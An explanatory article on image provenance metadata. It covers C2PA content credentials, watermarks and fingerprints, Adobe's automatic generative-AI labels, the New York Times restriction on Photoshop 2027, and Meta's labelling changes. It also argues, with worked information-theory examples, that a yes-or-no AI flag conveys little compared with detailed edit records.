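# What provenance metadata should record beyond whether AI was used

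## What is a provenance record, and what does it prove?

Provenance metadata is information that accompanies a digital file and describes where the file came from and what people or programs did to it afterwards. For a photograph, it may include the make of the camera, the time of capture, the program used to crop the picture, and whether that program used a generative model to fill in part of the scene. A provenance record is any such information in a form that software can read. Records range in detail from an AI flag, a yes-or-no mark of whether AI had some part in making the file, to signed edit histories, which list the changes, the tools used to make them and the earlier files that went into the result.

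Engineers tie a file to its history in three ways. They write the history into the file next to the picture, hide a signal in the picture itself, or compute a short code from the picture and look it up in a database. Public debate often confuses these methods. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) read 43 bills and laws and six other policy documents from the United States and the European Union and found the terminology inconsistent. In wider discussion, "AI watermarking" can mean hidden signals, metadata tags or other labels. The researchers use "watermarking" only for patterns embedded in the content, which is the useful sense here.

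### Metadata that anyone can rewrite

Cameras have written records into photographs for decades. The usual format is Exif (Exchangeable Image File Format), which holds details such as the camera model, the exposure and the date. News agencies add captions and credits in a format from the IPTC (International Press Telecommunications Council). Neither format protects its contents. Anyone with a free metadata editor can change the date or the camera model without leaving a trace in the file.

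From January 2027, California's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms to detect and show provenance data that complies with widely adopted specifications. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study of the field, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn that this rule could put manipulated Exif and IPTC entries in front of a large public, because it treats such metadata like secure provenance data.

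People can alter a file that carries a signed provenance record, but software that checks the file will detect the change. The main open standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Engineers call a record in this format a manifest, and the public name is a content credential.

### One photograph, from camera to website

When a reporter photographs a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard, the camera follows the steps in C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*. Its software assembles a set of assertions, each a statement about the picture, including details of the camera, a thumbnail, and an entry recording that the file is new and does not derive from an older one. Another assertion holds the hard binding, which is a cryptographic hash. A program computes this short number from the bytes of the file, excluding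 the part that holds the manifest, and changing even one of those bytes produces a completely different number. The camera then creates and signs a claim that lists the assertions with a hash of each.

Signing uses a pair of keys, two long numbers that belong together. The camera keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the claim. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that private key and that the claim has not changed since. The signer is the company, device or person that holds the private key and vouches for the claim. Because a key has no name attached, the signer also needs a certificate, a document in which a certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, attests that the key belongs to, for example, a particular camera maker. The C2PA coalition prefers established technology and uses X.509 certificates,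 the kind that also secures websites (C2PA, 2025). Certificates expire, so a manifest can include a trusted time-stamp, which lets software confirm years later that the certificate was valid on the day of signing. The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest, which the camera writes into the JPEG file.

If someone paints a car out of the flood scene with a program that ignores manifests, the picture no longer matches the hard binding. If the forger updates the hash to match, the assertion no longer matches the claim, and if the forger corrects the claim as well, the signature fails. A new signature requires a private key, and unless the forger has stolen the camera maker's, the certificate will show a different signer. Deleting the manifest is far easier and leaves an ordinary photograph with no signed record.

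C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) describes how an editing program that supports the standard adds to the record. The program starts a new manifest with an "opened" action, an entry in the edit list that points to the reporter's photograph as the parent ingredient, the file the new one derives from. Further actions describe the changes, with the time, the program's name, and a source type that classifies the material as, for example, a person's edit or a model's output. Editing changes the picture's bytes, so the program computes a new hard binding and signs the new claim, normally with a key belonging to the program's maker. The camera's manifest stays in the file beside the new one.

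Only the newest manifest has a hard binding that a reader's software can check against the current picture. The camera's original bytes are no longer available to hash, so the reader has to trust that the editing program checked the camera's record properly when it opened the file.

Finally the picture goes to a newspaper's website. The site's software will probably scale it down for phone screens, which breaks the hard binding unless the software signs a manifest of its own, and some sites drop the record altogether. If the record survives, a reader may be able to click an icon marked "Cr" to see who signed it, when, and with what tool, or can upload the file to a free checking page. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) explains the results. "Valid" means that neither the credential nor the file has changed since signing, though the signer could be anyone. "Trusted" means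 that the signer's certificate also comes from an issuer on the C2PA Trust List, the coalition's register of approved issuers. Anyone who sets up a private certificate can get a "valid" result for any file, so if a website shows both results with the same green tick, readers can't tell whether the signer is trusted, which is the more important part of the check.

### Finding a record that has come loose

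The maker of a manifest can keep a copy outside the file, in an online repository. Software can then use a soft binding (a watermark or a fingerprint) to find that copy from the picture alone. The specification calls a manifest that can be recovered this way a durable content credential.

An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or the sound. An encoder makes slight changes that people do not notice, and a decoder reads them back, even after the file has been through a good deal of handling. Young and colleagues distinguish robust watermarks, which engineers design to withstand alteration, from fragile ones, which they design to break under mild changes. A watermark carries only a small number of bits, called its payload. The payload has room for an identifier that leads to a manifest in a repository, but not for a thumbnail, a list of edits and a certificate. Watermarks usually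 have no digital signature, and an attacker may be able to remove one or copy it onto another picture. Only people who have the decoder can use a watermark, and some owners share the decoder only with staff or licensed partners.

A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from how a picture looks or how a recording sounds, without adding anything to the file. Unlike the hash in a hard binding, it stays the same, or nearly so, when somebody compresses or resizes the file. Music-matching services recognise songs on the same principle. Platforms cannot strip a fingerprint, since anyone can compute it again, and the method works on files that nobody prepared in advance. But a fingerprint contains no history, so it is useful only if someone has stored the same code in a database next to a record. Two different pictures can also produce matching codes. Young and colleagues advise having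 a person check possible matches, which means storing thumbnails as well as codes, at considerable cost. For results shown to the public, they favour a manifest backed by a watermark, and they leave fingerprints to investigators who examine single cases by hand.

### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature establishes which key holder made a statement, and that neither the statement nor the file has changed since. C2PA deliberately does not check whether the statement is accurate. The guiding principles reprinted in its specification limit the standard to checking that assertions belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with. Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded C2PA, write that validated provenance "is not proof that the content is true" and that readers can trust the content no more than they trust the signer.

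The flood picture can pass every check and still mislead. Somebody may post it two years later as evidence of this week's storm. The date in the record would expose the trick, but only to a reader who opened the record. Or the reporter may have pointed the camera at a laptop screen that displayed a generated flood, and the camera would correctly sign a record that its sensor captured those pixels. Some makers try to detect this with a separate test. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a 3D check that the lens faced a three-dimensional subject, not a flat image on a display. This check provides evidence about the scene, which the signature doesn't.

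Readers may also mistake who is vouching for a record. The signer of the flood picture is probably the camera maker and, after editing, the software company. The reporter does not appear in the record. *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft specification, addresses this by describing an extra signed statement with which a named person or organisation can document their part in making the file. The signer doesn't vouch equally for every assertion either, since the C2PA specification separates those the signer created from those its software only gathered when it drew up the claim. A signer can also attach a manifest to a file long after the file was made, and the account of its origin is then only the signer's word. Even an honest record may be incomplete. C2PA encourages toolmakers to let creators control whether certain provenance data is included, partly to protect privacy, so a short edit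 list is weak evidence that few changes were made.

Apple's Reference Image feature, introduced with the iPhone 18 Pro in September (Apple, 2026), is designed to prove less, but to prove it more firmly. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) explains the mechanism. Apple briefed Gregory, who has long worked on trusted-capture tools, before the launch. Each sensor generates its own private key on the factory line and never releases it. When the user selects a special mode, the sensor signs its raw data before any processing, and the phone's security chip signs details such as the zoom. If the user later wants proof, Apple's servers check those signatures, apply the minimum processing that makes the data viewable and sign the result. The user then has an ordinary photograph that can be edited and an unalterable picture of what the sensor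 received. Anyone who sees both can spot a change, such as a missing car, without a list of edits. Apple's signature is the same on every Reference Image, so it reveals nothing about the photographer. The signature does not show that the scene was real, and Gregory points out that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud checks look for photographs of screens.

A missing record proves even less than a valid one. In its deployment guidance, C2PA advises readers to treat files with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". That is sound advice for invalid credentials, but it goes too far for missing ones while most cameras and programs write no credentials, because it would cast suspicion on nearly every genuine photograph. Young and colleagues see the same risk and ask the industry to work on keeping authentic media from being discredited for lacking a record.

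### Who runs C2PA and who uses it

C2PA is a non-profit standards body under the Linux Foundation. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic founded it in February 2021, and the first specification followed in January 2022. According to C2PA's news pages, Sony, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined the steering committee over the next few years, and TikTok joined in July 2026. The current specification is version 2.4, according to deployment guidance from that month.

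C2PA said in February 2026 that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications. By mid-May, 54 products from 31 companies had passed its conformance programme, which tests whether a product implements the standard correctly and securely. The conformance figure is the better guide to how many signers have met an outside test, though the programme was then less than a year old and had a queue.

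Devices that write credentials include the Leica M11-P, Nikon Z6 III and Canon EOS R1 cameras and the Google Pixel 10 phone. Sony's cameras sign still pictures but, as of December 2026, not video. Google's Photos app also writes credentials, and OpenAI uses the standard for generated material. LinkedIn, YouTube and the US military's public media library display credentials. The British government began a trial of them on some of its digital content in October 2026. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* tells the public that the technology can confirm that an item comes from government and "has not been changed in a misleading way". The record can support the claim about origin and list changes, but the viewer has to judge whether a change is misleading.

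The display closest to everyday use is in Google Messages, the texting app on Android phones. *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) describes the feature, which arrived by early September. If a photo, video or sound clip still carries a credential, a user can press on it and tap "Info" to find a section headed "How this was made". The entry may show that the file was captured by a camera, edited with AI tools or edited with other tools. If the record shows an edit but lacks the detail to classify it, the app shows a message that the picture "may have been edited by AI tools".

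## Why does a yes-or-no AI flag say so little?

On 24 November 2026, The Verge and the photography site PetaPixel reported that the New York Times had told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on assignments for the paper. The instruction covers version 28.0.0, which Adobe had released two weeks earlier, and every later update. Meaghan Looram, the paper's director of photography, and Josh Haner, one of the department's deputies, gave the instruction in an email. They warned that some functions use generative AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users", and that this could leave metadata in a file identifying the photograph as AI-generated. A Times spokesperson confirmed the instruction to both outlets.

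The editors described the measure as provisional and did not name a feature. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* that nobody has identified a Times photograph with an undisclosed alteration or a wrong label. Adobe had not answered The Verge's questions when the report appeared, and Januschewsky (2026) writes in *Photoshop 2027* that the company had answered no press enquiry by 26 November.

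The Times forbids photographers to add, remove, move or distort people and objects in news photographs. In 2025 it told readers that it makes only "minimal adjustments to color", a statement that Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026) reproduces from The Verge. Freelancers also may not submit anything "generated, modified or enhanced" by generative AI, according to an email that Dupré reported in Futurism. A freelancer who removes a speck of dust with a generative tool therefore breaks this rule, even if the picture still shows exactly what was in front of the lens.

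The paper still supports provenance metadata, according to PetaPixel. In 2019 it was a founding partner of the Content Authenticity Initiative, the industry group from which content credentials grew, and in 2021 its research team built a prototype that kept a news picture's history from capture, through editing in Photoshop, to the published page. But its editors fear that a technically correct label could lead readers to think that a real event never happened.

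Some photographers had already asked Adobe to keep the two kinds of editing separate. Palmer (2025), a photojournalist who teaches at the University of Richmond, proposed a "Photoshop Neutral" without generative AI.

### What Adobe's programs write into a file

According to Adobe's FAQ on its automatic labels, its programs attach C2PA metadata in the background when someone uses a "qualifying" generative AI tool to create or change content. The metadata may include the application, the generative model, the date and time of use, a unique identifier for the content, and whether the tool generated all of the content or modified it. Adobe adds no visible label, and each platform that receives the file decides what to show its users. Adobe began adding the metadata across its applications in August 2026.

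Users cannot turn this record off, which Adobe attributes to new transparency laws, including California's AI Transparency Act and the EU's AI Act. The record is easy to confuse with Content Credentials, an optional Photoshop setting that saves the editing history. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, describes a complaint that photographs edited with the Generative Remove tool in Lightroom, another Adobe photo editor, still carried the AI label after the user had switched Content Credentials off. A moderator on Adobe's forum replied that this was by design.

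Brinsa tested the same thing in Photoshop 2027. After an edit with Generative Fill, which creates new content for a selected area, every JPEG, PNG and WebP file carried the AI record, even though both credential settings were "None". Only a BMP file lacked it, because that format has nowhere to store it. Photoshop displayed a warning only at export, after the edit had been made.

According to Adobe's FAQ, only generative tools trigger the record, and "traditional AI-powered features" do not. That should exempt automatic selection, an older function that The Verge said might now count as AI. But Januschewsky could not find a complete list of qualifying tools on Adobe's site, and could not determine whether Relight, a new function that adds virtual light sources to a photograph, triggers the record.

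Whether other tools count as generative AI depends on their settings. Since October 2024, Photoshop's Remove tool has offered three modes: generative AI on, generative AI off, and Auto, in which the software chooses the technique area by area. If a user drags the crop frame beyond the edge of the picture, Photoshop may also fill the new space with generated content, depending on a toolbar option. Neither tool is known to have prompted the Times's email, but a careful photographer could trigger the record by accident with either one.

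The paper responded by banning a version of Photoshop. Brinsa thinks this was the right decision because a photographer on deadline can check a version number in seconds. But the ban removes only some of the tools that can trigger a label. The Times still allows the previous release, Photoshop 2026, which also has Generative Fill and Adobe's automatic labelling, so photographers have to use their own judgement about the tools that remain.

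### Why "modified" is still too coarse

Adobe's record goes further than an AI flag because it separates wholly generated content from content that a generative tool modified. The record therefore distinguishes an invented street scene from a photograph of a real street. C2PA's list of source types, which the next section covers, provides standard terms for this distinction.

"Modified" covers a wide range of edits. Januschewsky's example is a photographer who removes a drinks can from a pavement. Another photographer might use the same tool to remove a police officer from the same pavement, and Adobe's list of what the automatic metadata may contain would fit both files. The list has no entry for which part of the picture changed, how large that part was, or what was there before. As Januschewsky puts it, the label shows that someone used a tool, but not how much the tool changed.

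An AI label can remain on a file after the generated content is gone. Several users on Adobe's forum report that the label stays when they delete the generated layer before exporting, so the finished picture may contain no generated pixels. Accounts conflict, however. One forum expert says that any generative use triggers the record at export, while another user says that version 27.8 let him decline it after Generative Remove. No Adobe employee resolved this in the thread that Brinsa read. Adobe's documentation for a different product, *C2PA metadata in Creative Studio*, describes a record that remains when the software crops or resizes an image. Keeping the record is sensible, since otherwise a small crop would erase the history. But if the crop removes the only generated corner, "modified" is still true of the file's history and no longer describes anything a viewer can see.

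The opposite case is just as common. The Lightroom moderator advised users who want to avoid the label to do small repairs with the Heal tool, which is not generative and covers a blemish with texture from elsewhere in the photograph. A patient editor can use such tools to hide a blemish, a drinks can or a person without creating the automatic record, because the law and Adobe's trigger are about generative tools. Two photographers can therefore make the same change to the same picture and only one file will have a label. The label shows a viewer which kind of tool was used, but not whether the scene really looked like that.

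Secchi (2026), in *The New York Times tells photographers to avoid Photoshop 2027*, argues from a working photographer's perspective that a picture editor should be able to ask what the photographer changed and get a straight answer. That is hard when the software made a choice the photographer never noticed. An entry reading "modified with generative AI" doesn't identify the change, so the picture editor would still have to telephone the photographer or compare the file with the camera original.

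### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Meta ran into the same problem on a far larger scale in 2024. That May it began labeling pictures, video and audio on Facebook, Instagram and Threads "Made with AI". It applied the label when an uploader disclosed the use of AI or when its systems found standard industry indicators in the file, such as C2PA or IPTC metadata. Adobe's programs wrote such indicators even after small generative edits.

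Within weeks, photographers complained that the label was appearing on real photographs. One of them, former White House photographer Pete Souza, suspected that a change to Adobe's cropping tool had caused it. Others had used a generative tool only to remove a spot. The metadata in these cases accurately recorded that someone had used a generative tool, but Meta presented this as "Made with AI", which most people would take to mean that a model had produced the picture.

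Meta acknowledged that its labels did not always match what people expected or give enough context, and in July 2024 it changed the wording to "AI info", which users could select to read more. The new label was harder to misread but less informative, since it appeared above both wholly synthetic portraits and portraits with a repaired background.

In September 2024 Meta began to treat the two groups differently. When it detects that AI generated the content, it keeps "AI info" visible on the post. When it detects that somebody used AI tools to edit existing content, it places the label in the post's menu, where a viewer has to look for it. Brinsa's timeline, published in December 2026, ends with that arrangement. (Meta has separate rules for advertisements.)

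Moving the label fixed the photographers' main complaint, but Meta still sorted pictures into the same two categories that Adobe records. A wedding picture with a stray hair removed and a news picture with a rewritten banner would both count as "edited", so both would have their label in the menu. The move in September 2024 stopped the harmless edit from looking too suspicious, but it made the serious one look too innocent. The metadata did not distinguish the two edits, so Meta could not have sorted them better from the metadata alone.

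Complaints continued in November 2026, when a professional photographer wrote on Adobe's forum that Instagram had started to label clients' photographs as AI-generated, although they came straight from camera files. On export, Photoshop 2026 had reported that an AI-generated image had been used. This is one person's account, and no explanation from Adobe or Meta is known. LinkedIn says that it shows the Content Credentials icon on any image that carries them, but when Brinsa uploaded a picture that Photoshop had marked with the AI record, the icon appeared while he was drafting the post and disappeared once he published it. A picture from Firefly, Adobe's image generator, kept its icon. This was a single informal test, but it shows how much readers depend on the platform's choices.

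### Machine processing in an ordinary phone photograph

If "AI was used" covered all machine learning, not just generative tools, almost every new photograph would qualify. Phone manufacturers use computation to make up for small lenses and sensors.

Some of this estimating began long before phone cameras. In a conventional digital camera, a mosaic of red, green and blue filters covers the sensor, so each point measures only one of the three colours. Software estimates the other two from neighbouring points. Two thirds of the colour values in a full-resolution photograph are therefore estimates, and hardly anyone regards this as manipulation.

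A phone then goes considerably further, usually in the second or two after someone presses the shutter:

- It takes a burst of frames, aligns them and merges them, which reduces noise and preserves detail in both bright and dark areas. Google's engineers published their method, HDR+, in 2016. Apple's Deep Fusion, from 2019, uses machine learning to combine several exposures pixel by pixel.
- It estimates the colour of the light. In dim scenes, where simple methods often fail, Google's Night Sight mode uses a model trained on photographs for this.
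- It identifies parts of the scene, such as faces and sky, and adjusts each of them separately. In portrait mode a neural network finds the outline of the person, and the phone blurs everything else to imitate a larger lens.

These steps normally change how a scene looks, as the choice of film or lens did before, without adding people or objects to it. Other functions are harder to classify. In March 2023 a Reddit user blurred a picture of the moon until the craters disappeared, displayed it on a monitor and photographed the screen with a Samsung phone from across a dark room. The phone's picture showed crisp craters. Samsung explained that its software recognises the moon and applies a deep-learning model to enhance the detail. The same side of the moon always faces Earth, so the added craters were roughly correct, but they were not in the light that reached the sensor.

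At very high zoom, the sensor in Google's Pixel 10 Pro records little more than smudges, so the phone uses a generative model to add plausible texture. Best Take, a Pixel feature from 2023, instead combines faces from several frames of a group photograph so that everyone is smiling. The faces are all real photographs, taken seconds apart, but the combined picture shows a moment that never occurred.

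A flag that means "machine learning played some part" covers all these cases, from noise reduction to the composite smile. A flag for generative models only would cover the zoom but probably miss Best Take, which does the most to change what the photo shows happening. Apple's Reference Image feature, described in the previous section, keeps a minimally processed picture beside the ordinary one because the ordinary one has been through too much processing for a simple statement about its origin to mean much.

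### How much information the flag carries

A flag is weak evidence of altered content when most images carry it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a picture desk receives 1,000 images, and 950 are flagged because a phone or an editing program used AI somewhere. In 50 of the 1,000, somebody altered the depicted content, for example by removing a person or inventing part of the scene, and all 50 are flagged. A flagged image then has about a 5.3% chance of showing altered content, compared with 5% for any image in the batch.

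| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content altered | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Content not altered | 900 | 50 | 950 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Suppose 50 of 1,000 images are altered, and 950 of the 1,000 carry an AI flag, including all 50 altered ones. The chance that a given image is altered is 5% before an editor sees the flag and 5.3% after, so the flag gives the editor almost no additional reason to check the image.

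Information theory expresses this as a single figure. Let A stand for whether an image's content was altered, and F for whether it carries the flag. The editor's uncertainty about A before seeing anything is the entropy, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

H(A) = −0.05 · log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 · log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.286 bits

This is far below one bit because a guess of "not altered" would be right 95% of the time. The mutual information is the average amount by which the flag reduces that uncertainty:

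I(A; F) = Σ p(a, f) · log₂ [ p(a, f) / (p(a) · p(f)) ]

The sum runs over the four cells of the table, where p(a, f) is the share of images in a cell, and p(a) and p(f) are the shares in its row and column. The altered and flagged images contribute 0.05 · log₂(0.05 / (0.05 · 0.95)), or about 0.0037. The unaltered and flagged images contribute about −0.0036, the unaltered and unflagged images contribute about 0.0037, and the empty cell, for altered and unflagged images, contributes nothing. The total is roughly 0.004 bits, a little over 1% of the 0.286 bits of uncertainty about whether an image was altered. A truthful record that separated the 50 altered images from the rest would provide all 0.286 bits.

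Adobe's extra category would not help in this example if all the images began as photographs, because every flagged file would be labelled "modified". If 10 of the 50 were wholly generated, the category would identify exactly those 10, and the information would rise to about 0.048 bits, a sixth of the total. The editor would still have 940 "modified" files to check, 40 of them with altered content.

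The result depends heavily on how many harmless images carry the flag. In the next table, all 50 altered images are still flagged, and only the total number of flags changes.

| Images flagged (of 1,000) | Chance that a flagged image is altered | Information supplied | Share of the 0.286 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 0.286 bits | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 0.186 bits | 65% |
| 500 | 10% | 0.052 bits | 18% |
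| 950 | 5.3% | 0.004 bits | 1% |

A flag becomes less useful as the tools that trigger it become common. Under Adobe's rule, which excludes traditional AI features, a typical newsroom would be well above the bottom row today. Its exact position depends on how often photographers use generative tools for routine repairs. Settings such as Auto, which can apply a generative method without the user choosing it, will probably increase the share of flagged images.

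The example favors the flag by assuming that every altered image carries one. Suppose instead that 10 of the 50 altered images were edited by hand, with tools that leave no flag, and that the desk still has 950 flagged images and 50 unflagged ones. Then 40 of the 950 flagged images are altered, about 4%, compared with 10 of the 50 unflagged ones, or 20%. The mutual information rises slightly, to 0.011 bits, but an editor who trusted the unflagged images would now be relying on the group more likely to be altered.

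The calculation is also limited because it treats alteration as a plain yes or no, though people disagree about which changes count. It gives a forged image of an atrocity the same weight as an image that slims someone's waist. The figure for the detailed record also assumes that the record is truthful. A record that omitted the alteration would supply less information, however many fields it had.

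### The case for a simple flag

An AI flag is more informative when the question is whether a picture is wholly synthetic. Take another 1,000 images, again with invented numbers, from a social feed where 200 are complete fabrications by an image generator and 50 are photographs retouched with a generative tool. The flag marks all 250. A flagged image has an 80% chance of being wholly synthetic, compared with 20% for an image picked at random from the feed, and the flag supplies 0.54 of the 0.72 bits needed on average to answer the question, or 75%. That is a lot of help to a viewer who wants to know whether the politician in a picture is a real person. Companies that run image models can also apply such a flag reliably, because they know that everything their models produce is synthetic.

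A yes-or-no flag is also simple to store and use. It needs a single bit, so it fits into the smallest watermark payload and into file formats with little room for metadata. Software makers don't have to agree on a vocabulary of edits, and a platform can act on the flag with one rule. The flag doesn't reveal who edited the picture, when, or in how many attempts, which matters to people with good reasons to keep that private. Viewers can take it in at a glance, though it would take experiments to tell whether it improves their judgement.

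Sometimes people only need to know whether AI was used. The Times's rule for freelancers bans a class of tools, whatever the result looks like, so a reliable flag for generative tools would show the photo desk every breach, and an edit list would add little. In November, the photographers couldn't see, while they were working, which click would set the flag. Adobe could fix that without changing the metadata by putting a clear notice beside each tool that sets the flag and publishing a list of those tools.

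These arguments work best for a narrow flag. Once the flag also covers retouching, denoising and zoom, harmless cases outnumber serious ones and the flag tells viewers little. A flag reserved for wholly generated files would keep most of its value, and Meta's visible label is now close to that. But a flag this narrow handles partly generated files poorly. If someone replaced one face in a photograph of a real crowd with a generated face, Meta would put the label in a menu, if it applied one at all.

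## What can a content credential say about generating and editing?

A manifest can classify each change to a file separately. For example, it can list a crop by a person and a repair by a generative model as two entries, and link both to the camera's record of the original. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) says that classifying each action gives audiences "a precise account of when and how AI was involved". It announces a white paper, dated 30 July 2026, that shows developers which fields to fill in. The white paper is advisory, and the technical specification takes precedence if they conflict.

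### The first entry: a new file or an existing one

An ordinary manifest must contain at least one list of actions, and the first list must begin with either "created" or "opened". "Created" means the file starts here, because someone pressed a shutter, opened a blank page in a drawing program or typed a prompt into an image generator. "Opened" means a program loaded an existing file to change it. A manifest can have only one of these entries. In version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, C2PA instructs validators, the programs that check manifests, to reject a claim if either entry appears anywhere except at the top of the first list.

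A "created" entry also needs a source type, such as the one for camera captures or, for a blank canvas, "empty". An "opened" entry doesn't need one, because the earlier file should have one, but it must point to exactly one parent ingredient. A validator rejects the claim if the pointer is missing or leads to the wrong kind of ingredient.

A reader who only wants to know whether a picture is wholly synthetic can often stop here. "Created" with the source type for fully generated media means a model made the whole file. "Opened" means the reader needs to check the parent file, and perhaps its parent, until a "created" entry turns up. If one of the earlier files has no manifest, the recorded history ends there. Validators report that file's provenance as unknown but do not treat this as an error.

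### The list of edits

After the first entry, a program can list what it did to the file. Version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, from 2025, defines about two dozen standard actions, including cropping, resizing, adjusting colour, adding text, trimming a video, dubbing its sound and translating it. Software makers can add their own action names, and there is an "unknown" action for when something happened that the program cannot specify.

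The standard action names "edited" and "enhanced" matter especially for AI edits. "Edited" is the general term for editorial changes, roughly those that affect what the content conveys. "Enhanced" covers changes that C2PA considers non-editorial, such as noise reduction and sharpening. C2PA applies the same distinction to the copies that websites make for different screens. If a list contains only the actions "published", "transcoded" and "repackaged", the signer is asserting that nobody has made an editorial change since the ingredient file. A newspaper could use such a list for the smaller versions of a photograph that it sends to phones.

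Only the name of the action is required in each entry. The program may add the time, the software, a free-text description, the area that changed and any settings. The settings can be very exact. For example, the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Assertions and actions*, documentation for the open-source software that many toolmakers build on, shows a colour adjustment with the name of an Adobe contrast control and its value, 26. The time is less reliable than the trusted time-stamp on a signature, because the program supplies it. An action has no field for the person who made the change, because C2PA removed the "actors" field in version 2.0.

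A content credential's list of actions is an incomplete record of the editing session. Apart from the first entry, the order has no meaning, so a reader can reconstruct the sequence only if the entries have timestamps. One entry may cover many strokes of the same tool. Editing programs don't normally sign after every step. In its implementation guidance, C2PA recommends creating a new manifest at significant moments, such as export, because signing takes work and each extra manifest slows checking.

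The list of actions has an optional field, allActionsIncluded. Setting it to "true" means the signer is stating that the list includes every action performed on the file. If the field is false or missing, readers may assume that other actions took place, so a photograph whose list shows only a crop could also have a generated sky. Even "true" is only the signer's statement, and the signer isn't making that statement if the program put the list among the assertions it merely gathered.

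### How the vocabulary classifies material

The source types come mostly from a list that the press standards body IPTC maintains. IPTC's *Digital Source Type* has 17 current terms and three retired ones. These eight are the most relevant to cameras and editing:

| Code in the file | What it covers |
|---|---|
| digitalCapture | A camera or recorder captured the material from real life |
| computationalCapture | A device merged several frames automatically, without generative AI |
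| compositeCapture | Someone combined several captures of real life |
| humanEdits | People changed the material with non-generative tools |
| algorithmicallyEnhanced | An algorithm altered the material without changing its main content |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Someone used a generative model to augment, correct or enhance the material |
| compositeSynthetic | Someone combined several elements, at least one of them generated |
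| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A generative model created the material |

The long code in the sixth row is central to the white paper's treatment of editing. IPTC introduced it in 2023. *New digital source type term added to support inpainting* explains that the existing term for synthetic composites was not specific enough for inpainting, in which a model fills a selected area, or outpainting, in which it extends a picture beyond its edges. In September 2024 IPTC changed the term's public name to "Edited using Generative AI" but kept the old code so that existing software would keep working. The file therefore contains the word "composite" even if the edit was a single repair.

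The same update added a term for merging several exposures, so the metadata for an ordinary phone picture doesn't need to suggest that AI made it. The term's definition excludes generative AI, so it would not cover the generative zoom on Google's Pixel 10 Pro. For a group photograph assembled from several frames, like those from Best Take, the closest term is compositeCapture, which would at least show viewers that the scene combines more than one moment.

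IPTC also retired "Original media with minor human edits" because what counts as minor is subjective. Its replacement, humanEdits, covers any change that people make with non-generative tools. The new term is easier to apply consistently, but it doesn't show how much an edit matters. A photographer who covers a speck of dust with a conventional healing brush and one who uses the same brush to cover a politician would both write humanEdits.

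### Where the parts came from

An ingredient is an earlier file or input, and C2PA defines three ways in which it can relate to the present file:

- A *parent* is the file that a program opened and changed, such as a camera original.
- A *component* is something that a program placed into the file, such as a logo, a sound clip or a generated vehicle.
- An *input* is something that a program gave to a computational process, such as a prompt or a reference picture for a model.

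An ingredient can have its own manifest, which can refer to further ingredients, so a finished picture may have a branching history of records. The editing program must include the results of its own check on an ingredient's manifest. If an ingredient arrives without a manifest, the program may use a soft binding to find one, and must then mark the record as recovered that way.

C2PA also recommends a thumbnail for each ingredient. This may be the most useful entry for a picture editor, who can compare the thumbnail with the finished picture instead of interpreting action names. The comparison would reveal the removal of a person much more reliably than the removal of a speck.

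If a signer knows an ingredient's source type but has no manifest for it, as when an editing program calls an image generator and receives a plain file, the signer can record the source type directly on the ingredient. C2PA also allows this when a program prunes a branch of the history to keep the record small. The AI label survives the pruning, but the reader gets the latest signer's summary instead of the earlier signers' statements.

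### Which part changed

A region of interest shows where an action applied. It can be a rectangle, circle or polygon in a picture, a span of time, a range of frames or pages, or a passage of text. Signers can combine these. One example in the white paper marks an AI face replacement in a video by its place in the frame and its time, from 32.5 to 47 seconds. Another marks a sung phrase that a model replaced from 68 to 72 seconds into a recording. A region can also identify a single track, such as the captions.

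In a tagged PDF, a content credential can identify a region of text as a range of paragraphs, such as the third to the fifth in the first section. In an untagged PDF, it identifies the region by a page number and a rectangle on that page, which would also include any human-written lines inside the rectangle.

Signers can give the position and size of an edited area in a picture in either pixels or percentages. The white paper's tree-removal example uses pixels and gives a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high, 320 pixels from the left and 85 from the top. If a website halves the picture's width and height and keeps the old record as its parent, a program that draws the old rectangle on the smaller picture without rescaling it would cover only about 18% of the repaired area. Percentages avoid this problem, and C2PA prefers them for pictures that someone may resize later. Even with percentages,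 an editor that crops the picture after the repair has to work out the rectangle again.

C2PA recommends recording the region that an edit changed wherever the tool can do so precisely, but lets a program omit it, since some editing tools don't work within clear boundaries. Under version 2.2, a missing region means that the changed area is undefined. It may be the whole picture, as with a model that reduces noise everywhere, or a small patch that the program did not measure. A viewer program therefore can't infer from a missing region that the whole picture changed.

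### Models, prompts and settings

The newer AI disclosure assertion describes the model. It can include the model's type, name and web identifier, the scientific field of the content, and the level of human oversight, meaning how much people took part in the generation. A signer attaches it to a particular action or ingredient, so the credential for a picture with two generative edits can list a different model for each.

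Only the model type is required, and the white paper does not use it consistently. One example gives "diffusion", a family of models, while another gives an identifier for a software library, so a program that sorted files by model type would be comparing unlike things. The example for human oversight, "prompt_guided", distinguishes a prompted picture from an automatic process but doesn't show whether anyone checked the result for accuracy.

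A signer can also record what C2PA calls the generation recipe. Its input ingredients are the prompt, a negative prompt listing what to leave out, reference pictures, the model's settings and perhaps a mask marking the area to change. The settings in the white paper's example include the seed (the number that determines the model's random starting point), a guidance scale of 7.5 and 50 processing steps. The signer can also use hashes to refer to the model's training data.

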